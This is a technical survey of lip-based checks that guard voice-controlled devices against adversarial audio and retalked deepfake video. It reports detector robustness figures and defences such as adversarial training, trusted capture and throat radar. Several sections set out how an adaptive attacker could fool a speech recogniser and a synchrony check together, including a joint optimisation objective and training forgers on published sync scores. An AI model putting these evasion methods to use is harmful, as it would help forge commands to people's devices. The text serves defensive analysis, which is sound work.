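Blur did little damage to DiMoDif's performance. Its AUC was still 0.965 at the strongest setting, about 25 percentage points above that of AVFF, another detector. DiMoDif also did better than AVFF when the videos lost contrast or colour, but AVFF did better at every strength of random noise (a grainy picture) and video compression.

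The lip reader that supplies DiMoDif's features was similarly affected. Koutlis and Papadopoulos show its output for one genuine clip, in which a man recalls someone with "great talent from a young age". With the strongest blur, it still read nearly the whole sentence correctly. With the second-strongest noise, it produced a sentence that included "you can see how i beat the grass down" and shared only 5 of the 18 words in the audio transcript. With the strongest noise it produced no text, and with heavy compression it again produced fluent nonsense. A transcript check would have flagged this genuine speech as an attack because of the poor video.

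One likely reason for the difference is that blur removes fine detail but leaves the outline of the mouth and its movement. Grain changes at random from frame to frame, which can look like movement. Compression saves space partly by discarding small changes between frames, and the lip reader relies on small changes around the lips.

Distorting the sound had much less effect. With the strongest noise, echo, pitch change and audio compression, DiMoDif's average AUC was 0.993. Poor video is therefore likely to cause more problems for a lip check than poor audio.

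These tests also give some idea of what poor light does, although they used videos distorted by software, not filmed in dim rooms. Dark pictures have less contrast, but lower contrast had little effect on DiMoDif or LipFD. A camera in a dim room also amplifies its sensor signal, which adds grain, and keeps the shutter open longer, which blurs fast movements. If the results carry over to real cameras, grain is the main danger, and a lamp or infrared light next to the camera might help more than brightening the picture afterwards with software.

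Detectors differ in which distortions hurt them. Blur and pixelation noticeably worsened LipFD's performance, probably because it partly relies on fine flaws that retalking software leaves around the mouth. Its average AUC under compression was 0.886. When adversarial audio accompanies untouched video, there are no such flaws to detect, so DiMoDif's results are more relevant than LipFD's.

These AUCs don't guarantee similar results in practice, for two reasons. First, if blur makes every clip look more suspicious, the AUC can stay high while a threshold set on sharp video flags most genuine speech. Second, the test videos are easy in another respect. Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2023) note in *AV-Lip-Sync+* that the faces in FakeAVCeleb look straight at the camera. DiMoDif did far worse on DFDC, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.59, depending on the training data. Many DFDC videos show several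 people talking, people moving about, or wide shots.

### Sound that arrives late

Errors in recording or encoding commonly shift the sound of a whole genuine video by a few frames, as Feng, Chen and Owens (2023) point out in *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection*. A check that required perfect timing would reject all of these videos.

They solve this by tracking how the delay changes. For each video frame, a synchrony network estimates the probability of each of 31 possible delays, from 15 frames early to 15 frames late. A second network learns from genuine videos how these estimates usually develop over two seconds, and the detector flags sequences to which this network assigns a low probability. A constant delay of three frames passes because it is common in genuine video, but a delay that jumps from one word to the next is rare and gets flagged. The method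 needs no forged examples for training, which would suit a defender who has plenty of genuine commands and hardly any attacks.

SyncNet's confidence score also tolerates a constant delay, but it is less tolerant of a delay that varies during a clip, because no single shift then fits the whole clip.

Liu and colleagues measured how an unreliable network affects LipFD. They slowed an Android phone's connection, recorded WeChat video calls and streamed video, and cut the recordings into five-second clips. The figures are the share of English clips, genuine and fake together, that LipFD classified correctly.

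| Network delay | Video calls | Streamed video |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| 200 milliseconds | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| 500 milliseconds | 52.9% | 61.0% |

Liu and colleagues explain that in calls the sound falls behind the picture, while in streams a slow network mainly makes the picture worse. If so, the sync problem lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points at each delay. The loss of picture quality lowers it much more, since accuracy on streams alone fell by 29 points. The recordings were only a minute long, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The figures also don't show how many of the errors were false alarms. A camera built into the same device as the microphone avoids the network.

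### Turned heads and covered mouths

The best measurements of the effect of head angle come from lip reading, not from detectors. They show how much harder it becomes to read words from the mouth as the head turns, and any effect on false alarms is inferred from this.

People often turn their heads while speaking. In two large video collections, Teng and colleagues found that the face was turned more than 30 degrees to the side in 27 per cent of frames from BBC programmes and 35 per cent from TED talks. Someone giving a command while cooking may turn away even more.

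Moderate head turns make lip reading only slightly less accurate. On TED talks, the lip reader that Teng and colleagues designed for turned heads had a word error rate of 29.8 per cent when the average angle was below 15 degrees, and 33.1 per cent when it was above 30. The rate for an older model, which had no information about the angle, rose from 37.5 to 42.0 per cent. Jain and Harte found that side views reduce accuracy far more.

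How the software crops the picture may also matter. *Learning Visual Speech Representations via Cross-Modal Distillation and Joint Face-Lip Modeling* (2026) reports that errors rose with head angle for a model that saw only the lips, but had no significant link with angle for models that saw the whole face, alone or together with the lips. The cheeks and jaw also move during speech and stay visible when half the mouth is hidden. But seeing the whole face does not help every detector. C-MIND's performance fell almost to chance when Zong and colleagues gave it whole faces.

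Unfamiliar video can affect lip-reading more than the angle of the face does. Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, built a new test set that resembles the standard TED clips in length, age, gender, skin tone, head angle, background noise and speaking speed. Auto-AVSR's word error rate from the lips alone still rose from 19.1 per cent on the standard clips to 45.5 per cent on the new ones, and Llama-AVSR's rose from 24.0 to 81.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on one small test set have made the models look better than they are.

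If a check flags a six-word command when the lip reader gets at least three words wrong, and the lip reader's errors are independent, these error rates would produce the following false alarm rates.

| Change in the video | Lip-reading errors | Genuine commands flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| From facing the camera to turned more than 30° (Teng and colleagues) | 29.8% → 33.1% | 25% → 32% |
| From standard clips to new, similar ones (Lin and colleagues) | 19.1% → 45.5% | 9% → 57% |
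| From a front camera to a side camera (Jain and Harte) | 65% → 93% | 88% → over 99% |

All of these lip readers accept any sentence, so their error rates are high to begin with. For a lip reader trained on a short list of commands, the earlier estimate was that the check flags 1.6 per cent of genuine commands. If turning the head raised the lip reader's errors in the same proportion as in the first row, the check would flag 2.1 per cent. But a lip reader trained on the right commands may not have been trained on video from the user's kitchen, and the second row suggests that this could raise the rate far more.

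Results for recognisers that also use sound are a poor guide to how well a lip check would work. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, Auto-AVSR's error rate with sound was 13.5 per cent for faces turned less than 30 degrees and only 15.1 per cent for those turned more than 60, because the sound made up for nearly everything the camera missed.

The same problem affects research on covered mouths. *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation* (2025) describes a recogniser trained on videos with objects pasted over the mouth, then tested on videos with pictures of hands in the same place. This training helps transcription because the recogniser can fall back on the sound. But a lip check needs evidence independent of the sound, and a mask or a hand removes that evidence.

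### Do errors differ between speakers?

Language affects accuracy in some tests. In video calls with a 100-millisecond delay, LipFD classified 81.7 per cent of English clips correctly, but only 72.5 per cent of Chinese ones. The gap was wider in streamed video, at 90.2 against 74.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pronunciation and intonation. A simpler explanation is that LipFD was trained on English TED talks.

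Koutlis and Papadopoulos say that DiMoDif works well on Korean, based on an average precision of about 98 to 99 per cent. But average precision rises with the share of fakes in the test set. AUC doesn't, and DiMoDif's AUC on the Korean videos was only 0.57 to 0.73. In the test on internet videos, however, the ten genuine English videos had the same median share of flagged footage as the 65 in other languages, mainly Russian, Ukrainian and Italian.

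The evidence on gender and skin tone is indirect. When Lin and colleagues stopped matching the skin tones in their test set to those in the standard one, the error rates of five recognisers fell by a relative 4 to 10 per cent. When they stopped matching gender, the rates changed by 5 per cent or less, except for Llama-AVSR's, which changed by 13 per cent. Women also made up a larger share of the clips that every model transcribed well than of those that every model got badly wrong. The recognisers used sound as well as video, and software guessed each speaker's gender and skin tone from the picture, so the results can't show whether a lip check would reject some groups more often. They are a reason to test for it, especially since apparent skin tone also depends on the lighting.

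Lin and colleagues could not match accent, among other factors, and say it might explain some of the remaining errors. An unfamiliar accent could cause false alarms by making the transcript of the sound wrong or by producing mouth shapes that were rare in the lip reader's training data. Speech affected by a stroke, facial paralysis or a stammer could cause false alarms in the same ways, and these may recur with every command. Even with an overall false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the device could reject a particular person half the time. A defender could reduce this risk by setting each user's threshold from their own earlier commands.

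### When the camera cannot see the mouth

A device also needs a rule for commands it can't check. Suppose the mouth is hidden, poorly lit or too far away in one command out of ten. The device could respond in four ways.

| Response | Effect on a million genuine commands | Opening for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | None | Hide the mouth, or wait until it is hidden |
| Refuse | 100,000 rejected | Cover the camera to make the device useless |
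| Ask again | 100,000 repeated | Keep trying |
| Use another check | 100,000 with an extra step | Attack the other check |

Accepting speech when the mouth is not visible is the most convenient rule, but it defeats the purpose of the check. Suppose again that the check catches 96 per cent of attacks when the mouth is visible. It would still catch 86 per cent of attacks made at random moments. But an attacker with a loudspeaker can wait until the lights are off or the room is empty, and one who can tamper with the video can add grain until the software no longer finds the lips. The check would catch none of these attacks, however well it works when the mouth is visible.

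Discarding only the unusable parts of a recording narrows the same gap but does not close it. Koutlis and Papadopoulos did this when screening long internet videos, where it is reasonable, but in a spoken command the discarded half-second might contain a word such as "open".

Refusing commands when the lips can't be seen would close this gap, but it would reject ten times as many genuine commands as the check wrongly rejects, and few people would keep a device that ignores them whenever they turn away.

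Asking the speaker to try again works if the problem is temporary. A prompt such as "Please look at me and say that again" can fix a turned head, but not a dark room or a mask. The device has to limit the number of attempts because each one gives an attacker another chance. An attacker with a 4 per cent chance of passing the check on each attempt has about a one in three chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

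If the device accepts another check, such as a code typed on a phone, when it can't see the speaker's lips, it is only as secure as the weaker of the two, because an attacker can cover the camera to avoid the lip check. The extra step can depend on the command. A device could play music without seeing anyone's mouth, but unlock the door only after a successful lip check or a code. People who wear a face covering, or who can't turn towards the camera because of a disability, would normally use the second check, so it has to be manageable for them every day.

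## Can an attacker make forged speech and lips agree?

An *adaptive attacker* knows about the lip check and designs the attack to pass it, rather than avoiding it by covering the camera. The attacker can search for noise that fools both the speech recogniser and the check, or alter the speaker's mouth in the video so that it forms the false words. The options depend on which signals the attacker can change.

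| Access | Example | What the attacker can change | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | Software that alters the microphone's signal | Every sound sample | The video still shows what the speaker's lips did |
| Sound and video | Software that feeds the device a false camera and microphone | Every sample and every pixel | Little except time |
| The scene | A loudspeaker, or a tablet held up to the camera | Whatever reaches the lens and the microphone | Echoes, room noise, glare |

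Ma and colleagues' attacks changed both sound and video, so they belong in the middle row. Adversarial noise is of little use to an attacker in the bottom row, because most of it stops working when a loudspeaker plays it to a microphone. But a forged video doesn't need to be as precise as adversarial noise, and the attacker could play one on the tablet.

### One search with two goals

Carlini and Wagner's search keeps the noise small while making the recogniser favour a chosen phrase. SyncNet's developers have put its code and trained parameters online, so an attacker could add a term for the synchrony check:

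minimise ‖δ‖² + c · J(x + δ, t) + λ · d(x + δ, v)

As before, δ is the noise and J is the recogniser's loss for the attacker's target phrase t. The new term d is SyncNet's distance between the altered sound and the mouth images v, and λ sets the weight of d. Both networks take the same sound samples, and the attacker can calculate how a small change to each sample affects either network. With 16,000 samples a second, many different noises produce the same wrong transcript, and the attacker searches among them for one that also keeps d low.

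The attacker doesn't need a perfect match. In the earlier invented example, the noise cut SyncNet's confidence from 6.4 to 3.6, and the alarm threshold was 5, so recovering half of the loss would be enough to avoid the alarm.

Even an attacker who can't calculate SyncNet's gradients can make several versions of the noise, run the check on each offline and send one that passes. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a synchrony score with an AUC of 0.90 catches about 57 per cent of attacks. If the attacker makes three versions and the check's errors on them are independent, it catches all three only 19 per cent of the time. The errors won't be independent for versions made from one recording, so a real attacker would probably need more versions.

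This is why a test on attackers who don't know about the detector is poor evidence of how it handles those who do. In such a test, the noise affects the detector only by accident. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes 1,002 fake face images made for a competition to get past automatic detectors. Ordinary image processing got only 8 per cent of them past one modern detector, while noise computed against that detector got 96.9 per cent past it without changing any pixel by more than 2 on a scale of 255.

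That experiment used still images, and the detectors looked for signs of synthesis. But it also shows that one search can meet many goals, since the same noise had to fool twelve detectors at once and got at least 83 per cent of the images past each of them. The goals did sometimes conflict. In an early version, Kim and colleagues smoothed the noise, which worked against some detectors but got no images past another.

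### Attacks on synchrony and speaker detectors

In *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio-visual Translation*, Nayak, Schuler and colleagues (2022) attacked SyncNet by applying the single-step gradient-sign method to Angela Merkel's video podcasts. Changing pixel values by 3 raised SyncNet's distance at the best time shift by 1.5 on average, with no visible loss of quality. That increase was about the difference between clips that people judged well synchronised and badly synchronised in the researchers' listening and viewing tests.

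An attacker on a speech recogniser needs to lower the distance between sound and video instead, which proved much harder. The same method barely lowered it, and larger steps raised it. Nayak and colleagues suggest that genuine pairs of sound and video are already close to their minimum distance, so a large step overshoots it.

The experiment shows that SyncNet is sensitive to computed noise, but it leaves open whether an attacker can improve a bad score. Adversarial or replaced sound starts with a larger distance than genuine sound, so there is more room to reduce it. The single-step method is also the crudest available, and an iterated search takes small steps to avoid overshooting.

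Nayak and colleagues also found that silences between words influence SyncNet most, followed by consonants made with closed lips or with the lip against the teeth. How far the jaw opens on a vowel hardly mattered. This supports the idea that adversarial audio can be detected because it adds hiss to quiet gaps. An attacker who included SyncNet in the search would presumably avoid adding hiss there.

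In *DARE*, Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2021) attacked an audio-visual speech recogniser, as Ma and colleagues had. An adaptive attacker must both fool the recogniser and pass a synchrony check. Forcing a whole command probably takes more distortion than changing a single word, which would make the check harder to pass.

A device that uses a speaker detector such as TalkNet to guard against audio from loudspeakers is vulnerable when the detector labels a silent face as speaking. Half of the clips in Chen and colleagues' attacks on TalkNet showed people who weren't speaking, but the reported measure, average precision, combines this error with the harmless one of labelling a speaking face as silent. Adding noise to the video lowered average precision far more than adding noise to the sound, and adding noise to both lowered it most. Five volunteers who compared attacked clips with originals were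 correct 53 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

The limit on audio noise was very tight. If the samples ran from −1 to 1, the limit equals about 16 on the scale where Ma and colleagues' mildest attack used 256. Knowing more about the model also helped the attacker. TalkNet has two extra outputs, one for sound and one for video, that it uses only in training, and attacks on all three outputs did more damage than attacks on the final output alone.

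No published attack from 2025 or 2026 seems to target a speech recogniser and a lip check together. *Evaluating the Vulnerability of Deepfake Detectors to Multimodal Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a student project with advisers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, notes that researchers mostly attack deepfake detectors one stream at a time.

One recent result suggests that a synchrony check hinders attackers. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* compared four attacks on models that recognise everyday events, such as a dog barking. Attacks that worked better on models the attacker didn't have also left the models' features for sound and picture less similar. The researchers then built an attack that deliberately makes these features less similar. An attacker who has to pass a synchrony check must keep the features similar, and so gives up this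 advantage. It is not known whether the same holds for speech and lips.

### Choosing words that fit the lips

An attacker who controls only the sound can also replace the speech with words that fit the speaker's lip movements. Translators do this when dubbing films. They first match the length of the speech to the lip movement, then try to use sounds that close the lips at the moments when the actor's lips close.

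Nayak and colleagues used SyncNet to score how well speech matched lip movement in the television series *Heroes*, in the original English and in the German dub. When the speaker was visible, SyncNet's confidence averaged 3.6 for English and 1.9 for German. When the speaker was off screen, it was 1.5 in both languages. So by SyncNet's measure, professional dubbing matched the picture only slightly better than off-screen speech did.

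Some dubbed clips nevertheless had a smaller distance than the originals. They lasted 1.17 seconds on average, and Nayak and colleagues attribute the result to the large random variation in scores for very short clips. That variation is a problem for a device that takes short commands. An attacker who had hours of video of the owner, or who listened in for long enough, could find a second in which the owner's lips happen to fit "open the door". This requires no skill with neural networks, but it works only if the check accepts very short clips and the owner talks a lot in front of the camera.

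### How retalking systems learn synchrony

An attacker who controls the video can instead alter the mouth movements to match the forged speech, using retalking software. Developers make this software for film dubbing and animated characters, and many train it with the same network that a defender would use to check whether speech and lips agree.

The early program Wav2Lip, from *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020), set the pattern. Some earlier systems trained a generator, which draws the mouth, together with a second network that judged the result. In one of them, LipGAN, the judge could tell matching from mismatched sound only 56 per cent of the time on a standard test set, so the generator had little to learn from it. Wav2Lip's developers first trained a modified SyncNet on real videos until it was right 91 per cent of the time. Then they froze it, so that it no longer changed. It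 scores a drawn mouth by

P = (v · s) / (‖v‖ ‖s‖)

where v is the list of numbers for the mouth and s is the list for the sound. P is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. During training, the generator draws a mouth, the frozen network scores it, and the gradient of the score shows how the drawing should change. The search for adversarial noise works in the same way, but has to start again for every recording. A trained generator has the skill stored in its parameters and can apply it to any new video.

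Newer systems use the idea in different forms. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LatentSync*, worked with a diffusion model, which forms a picture by removing noise in steps. They found that it learned mainly from visual information and synchronised poorly as a result, so they added SyncNet to the training. *Lip Forcing* (2026), which describes a system for real-time use, uses SyncNet's confidence, the very number that Ma and colleagues tested as an alarm. Each training example gets a weight of

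w = exp(2 × confidence)

so a clip whose confidence is half a point higher counts 2.7 times as much. The training uses only the score and never SyncNet's gradients. A defender who keeps a detector's parameters secret but reveals its scores may therefore still be giving attackers something to train on.

Retalked video can score higher than real speech. *From Inpainting to Editing* (2025) reports an average confidence of 8.56 for the chosen version of its dubbing model. Nayak and colleagues list averages between 6.3 and 7.8 for seven collections of genuine recordings. The videos differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that no minimum confidence would exclude retalked video while accepting genuine speech. A defender could flag suspiciously high scores, but a forger can easily avoid them by stopping training earlier.

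Forgers can use any published measure of lip sync as a training target, but a generator trained to raise one score can neglect whatever that score leaves out. *JUST-DUB-IT* (2026) argues that SyncNet-style measures are misleading for faces in profile, because they are fitted too closely to frontal videos and can favour distorted lips. Defenders can look for these distortions, at least until forgers use a better measure. *SyncReward* (2026) already offers one, a synchrony score fitted to human ratings. Training a generator on it raised the score of one dialogue clip from 0.17 to 1.84 and made the lip movements clearer. The score of a singing clip also rose, but the instrument the user had asked for was missing from the picture.

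Zong and colleagues argue that retalking fixes the coarse timing but still disturbs the finer relation between sounds and mouth shapes. Their detector, C-MIND, caught most of the retalked videos in their tests. But the retalking programs were trained to score well on networks like SyncNet. A forger who trained a generator against C-MIND would be much harder to catch, and Zong and colleagues did not test that case.

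The attacker needs a video of the victim, a recording or clone of the voice, and control of the video the device receives. The software rarely fails. Zong and colleagues got a usable video from about 98 per cent of their attempts with one program. Real-time systems also weaken the check that asks for a fresh phrase, because that check relies partly on giving the forger only a few seconds.

### Hidden and multiple detectors

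An attacker who doesn't know which detector a device uses has to attack a substitute and hope the result also works against the real one. Three experiments measured how often it does, but none tested a lip check on a speech recogniser.

| Task | Models the attacker had | Models the attacker didn't have |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person speaking? (Chen and colleagues) | Average precision falls from 100% to 65% | Almost no effect |
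| Everyday sounds with video (*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability*) | Up to 78% of attacks succeed | 32% succeed on average |
| Fake face images (Kim and colleagues) | 83% to 100% get through | 89% to 100% for public detectors, 58% for other teams' detectors |

The results differ at least partly because some attackers tried harder than others. Chen and colleagues used standard attacks and did nothing to help them carry over to other detectors. Kim and colleagues added several techniques for that purpose and spread the attack over twelve detectors. Their 58 per cent is the most useful figure for a defender, because it comes from detectors that rivals had built for the same competition. Hiding a detector seems to achieve almost nothing if it closely resembles public ones. The attack failed on more than a third of the images when the detector was unfamiliar. *What Makes Adversarial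 Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, also treats attacks that carry over as a practical threat.

Attacks on sound may carry over less well between models. *SoundBreak* found that its attacks on models that process sound, video and text had only limited success on models with a different design.

Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because a device reveals a little about its detector each time it accepts or refuses a command. Its maker can limit this by hiding the detector's score and locking the feature after a few failures, but an attacker who buys the same device can experiment for as long as they like.

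An attacker facing several detectors must fool them all, which is hardest when fooling one makes it harder to fool another. Kim and colleagues had this problem when some detectors cut out the face before examining it. Within their limit on pixel changes, they couldn't find noise that worked on both the whole image and the cut-out. A lip check could make attacks harder in the same way by varying how it crops the mouth, as long as the variation doesn't disrupt its scores for genuine speech.

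Combining checks also causes more false alarms. Suppose a device runs both C-MIND, which flagged 0.94 per cent of genuine videos, and a transcript check that flags 1.6 per cent of genuine commands. If the device raises an alarm when either check does, and their errors are independent, it would flag 2.5 per cent of genuine commands. Kim and colleagues' own entry in the detection half of the competition had this problem. It used the more suspicious of two detectors' verdicts, and caught nearly all ordinary fakes but also flagged many real images.

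A second detector can check head movements, which most retalking software leaves unchanged when it redraws the mouth. People's heads and lips move together when they speak, so redrawing only the mouth can create a mismatch. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* introduces a detector that looks for this mismatch, with an AUC above 97 per cent on retalked video. To pass it, a forger would also have to generate suitable head movements. The detector can't help against adversarial audio with untouched video, because the head and lip movements both come from the real speaker.

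### Training a detector to resist

In *adversarial training*, developers attack their own model during training and add the attacked examples, correctly labelled, to its training data. Chen and colleagues compared this with a new training loss for TalkNet. TalkNet turns the sound and the face in each frame into two lists of numbers. An attack succeeds by moving these lists from the region for "speaking" to the region for "not speaking", or the reverse. The new loss is meant to increase the distance the attack has to move them.

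They tried four extra terms. In the best pair, one term pushes the average list for speaking away from the average list for not speaking, and the other pulls together the sound list and the face list of the same frame. The attacks in the table changed both sound and video.

| Training | Average precision on all clips, no attack | Average precision under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 47.8% |
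| Best adversarial training | 92.2% | 60.0% |
| Best pair of new terms | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Best pair with adversarial training | 91.7% | 99.97% |
| Another pair of new terms | 92.2% | 49.3% |

(The last column uses only clips that every version had classified correctly, so it would be 100 per cent if the attack had no effect.)

On these figures, the new loss lowers accuracy on ordinary clips by less than one percentage point and nearly defeats the attack. One reason for caution is that combining loss terms doesn't reliably add their benefits. The term that separates the averages gave 81 per cent under attack when used alone, and a term that keeps each class compact gave 89 per cent, but the two together gave only 64 per cent. Results this erratic may not hold if the model is trained again.

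The other is that the attacks used TalkNet's original loss and ignored the new terms. A defence can make the gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the model's weak spots, and an attacker who studies the defence may find another way to exploit them. A proper test would use an attack designed for the new loss.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested adversarial training with five deepfake detectors, three attacks and two collections of video. It made the detectors more robust on the kind of data they had trained on, but some versions made them less robust on the other collection. A device maker would face the same problem with every new camera and room. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation for sound and video, because the developer has to calculate noise for many moments of every clip. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability*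 reduces this work by calculating the noise for a few sampled frames and reusing it for the frames around them.

A less demanding defence is to run the detector twice, the second time on a slightly smoothed copy of the input. Smoothing often disrupts computed noise, so it changes the detector's output more for an attacked input than for a clean one. Kim and colleagues used this change to spot attacked images, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.98 for the detector where it worked best. The signal largely disappeared when they compressed the images heavily, as many video calls do. An attacker who expects the smoothing can also account for it when searching for effective noise.

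### Adding a transcript check

An attacker who can change only the sound has much more trouble with the transcript check than with the synchrony check. The attacker can search for noise that improves the synchrony score, which depends on the sound, but no change to the sound can alter the lip reader's output, which depends only on the video. If the woman's lips formed "play some music", the lip reader will still produce something like "may some music", and only text close to that will pass.

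On GRID's six-word commands, only about 1 per cent of wrong sentences are close enough to pass a check that flags three or more differing words. The attacker therefore has to wait until the owner says something close to the command they want. This follows from how the check works, not from an experiment, and lip-reading errors would cause some close sentences to be flagged and let some more distant ones pass.

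An attacker who also controls the video can add noise to the pixels to mislead the lip reader. The attacker must then make the recogniser output the false text, the lip reader output a similar text and the synchrony network report a good match, all without people noticing the changes. Each extra goal probably requires more noise, but nobody seems to have measured how much, and the results for the twelve detectors in the image experiment suggest that a defence shouldn't rely on that extra noise.

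Good retalking passes both checks without any noise, so the double test that Schönherr and colleagues proposed stops only forgers who can't generate matching lip movements.

### Trusted capture

The remaining defense is to stop the attacker from changing the digital signals. In *trusted capture*, a chip next to the camera and microphone signs each stretch of the recording with a secret cryptographic key that never leaves the chip. The part of the device that acts on commands checks the signature and rejects any recording altered after signing. The chip has to sign sound and video together, with the time. If it signed them separately, an attacker could pair genuine video with genuine sound from another day, and both signatures would be valid.

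This would block adversarial noise and retalked video inserted between the sensors and the check, however much the attacker knows about the detector. The attacker would be left with the case in the bottom row of the first table, where adversarial noise is hard to use. They could still break into the chip or steal its key, but that is a different and usually more expensive kind of attack.

A signature proves only that the sensors recorded something. If an attacker holds up a tablet playing a retalked video of the owner, the chip will sign the recording, and the lips and sound will match. A depth sensor, which some phones use to check a face before unlocking, could reveal that the face is flat. Nobody seems to have tested trusted capture together with a lip check, so the case for it rests on this kind of reasoning. Trusted capture also doesn't protect a service that receives video from other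 people's cameras, unless those cameras sign their recordings too.

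## When is a camera better than other ways of verifying speech?

A camera helps only if it can see the speaker's mouth, and many voice-controlled devices have no camera. Other checks use the sound alone, the vibration of the speaker's body, radar or several microphones. Most of these test whether a live person produced the sound. Adversarial audio often starts from a live person's voice, so it can pass such a test and still produce the wrong transcript.

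### Transcribing half of the recording again

The cheapest check uses only the microphone and recogniser already in the device. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, transcribe the first half of a recording and compare the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Genuine speech gives nearly the same words both times. In one example, the whole recording produced "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and the first half produced "then good bye said the raps". When an attack made the recogniser output "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", the first half produced "he goes cancer". The attack failed on the first half because the attacker had computed the noise for the whole recording.

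The half-recording test had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 against Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. The synchrony score had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.90 against attacks with chosen words, though on different recordings and recognisers. By the same rough conversion as before, the half-recording test would catch about two-thirds of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The recordings averaged about four seconds, and Yang and colleagues did not try the test on one-word commands, which contain too little speech to compare.

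They also attacked their own test, with noise designed to produce the right words from both the whole recording and its first half. The AUC fell to 0.61 when the defender cut the recording at the point the attacker expected. Cutting at a random point raised it to 0.89, but an attacker who prepared for three possible cuts lowered it to 0.79.

*Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* then presented a targeted attack that passes the test. The attack changes each audio sample by at most 20 per cent of its own value, so the noise is loud where the speech is loud and nearly disappears in pauses. The recogniser transcribed one attacked recording as "transfer to bob ten dollars" and its first half as "transfer to bob", just as it would with genuine speech. The test's AUC was 0.52 with the recording cut in half and between 0.57 and 0.77 with other cuts. Part of the drop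 in AUC may come from the recogniser, Wav2letter+, which works out each letter from a limited stretch of sound and so may depend less on the missing half than DeepSpeech does.

This attack would probably make the synchrony score less effective too, because it adds little hiss to quiet gaps. Under the 20 per cent limit, a gap could become at most 1.6 decibels louder, compared with about 14 in the earlier invented example. A comparison with a lip-reading transcript doesn't depend on hiss, so it should still work.

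*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that evades the half-recording test by removing faint parts of the sound that listeners hardly miss. The test's AUC against this attack was 0.53. The attack causes transcription errors, but the attacker can't choose the new words, so it is of little use for giving a device orders.

### Sensors worn on the body

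*Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) describes VAuth, which uses a small vibration sensor in glasses, earbuds or a necklace. Speaking makes the skin of the face, throat and chest vibrate. VAuth compares this vibration with the microphone signal and passes only the matching stretches of speech to the voice assistant. It is designed to block a voice from a loudspeaker even while the wearer is talking, a situation that ordinary active speaker detectors handle badly.

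In tests with 18 people and 30 commands, VAuth accepted more than 97 per cent of the wearer's commands and wrongly accepted fewer than 0.1 per cent of other commands. It worked in five languages and while people were jogging, and it didn't need to learn the user's voice. If it rejects 3 per cent of genuine commands, that is about three times C-MIND's SyncSpeech rate. The user has to wear the sensor to give commands and recharge it about once a week.

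*WearID* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses the motion sensor in an ordinary smartwatch instead. The sensor picks up speech through the air from about 25 centimetres away, so the wearer presumably has to raise the watch towards their mouth. It takes only about 200 measurements a second, too few to record most of the voice directly. Frequencies above 100 hertz show up as lower ones, so a 230-hertz tone looks like a 30-hertz one. WearID applies the same distortion to the microphone's recording before comparing it with the sensor's.

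Wang and colleagues report that WearID was 99.8 per cent accurate in normal use. It detected 97 per cent of impersonation and replay attacks, and nearly all commands disguised as noise or sent as ultrasound. An attacker's loudspeaker would have to be very close to the watch to affect its sensor.

### Radar aimed at the throat

Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VoxAnchor*, measure throat vibration without touching the speaker. A radar 25 centimetres away sends out radio waves with a wavelength λ of about 4 millimetres and compares the phase of successive echoes, meaning the point that each wave has reached in its cycle. If the throat moves by a distance d, the round trip changes by 2d, and the phase changes by

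Δφ = 360° × 2d / λ

A movement of a hundredth of a millimetre changes the phase by just under 2 degrees. Neural networks then compare the vibration with the sound in 0.3-second stretches, which are short enough to reveal a single altered word.

Han and colleagues tested VoxAnchor, which checks speech against throat vibration, on recordings of 21 people reading set passages. When they paired the vibration with unrelated speech, the equal error rate was 1.7 per cent. They also deleted or replaced parts of the sound and compared VoxAnchor with Bohacek and Farid's lip-reading method for detecting deepfakes.

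| Change to the sound | Equal error rate, throat radar | Equal error rate, lip reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence deleted | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Sentence replaced, same person's voice | 4.1% | 15.3% |
| Word deleted | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Word replaced, same person's voice | 4.7% | 18.7% |

The radar did better every time, but this is weak evidence against cameras. Han and colleagues describe using a radar, a microphone and a laptop, but no camera, so it is unclear what video the lip-reading method used.

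The radar also works well only when the speaker is close and facing it. The equal error rate stayed below 5 per cent within 50 centimetres but exceeded 30 per cent at one metre. It was 21 per cent when the speaker was 45 degrees off to the side, and 23 per cent when they waved their arms. The radar therefore suits an oral exam at a desk, a use Han and colleagues propose, but not a kitchen. Consumer devices would also need new hardware or software, because none yet senses speech this way.

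### Several microphones in one device

Many smart speakers have a ring of microphones. A mouth and a loudspeaker send out sound differently, so the differences between the microphones' recordings can show which of them produced a command. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, use this in a system called ArrayID. For each frequency band f, it measures how much the sound energy E varies across the N microphones:

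F(f) = standard deviation of E₁(f), E₂(f), …, E_N(f)

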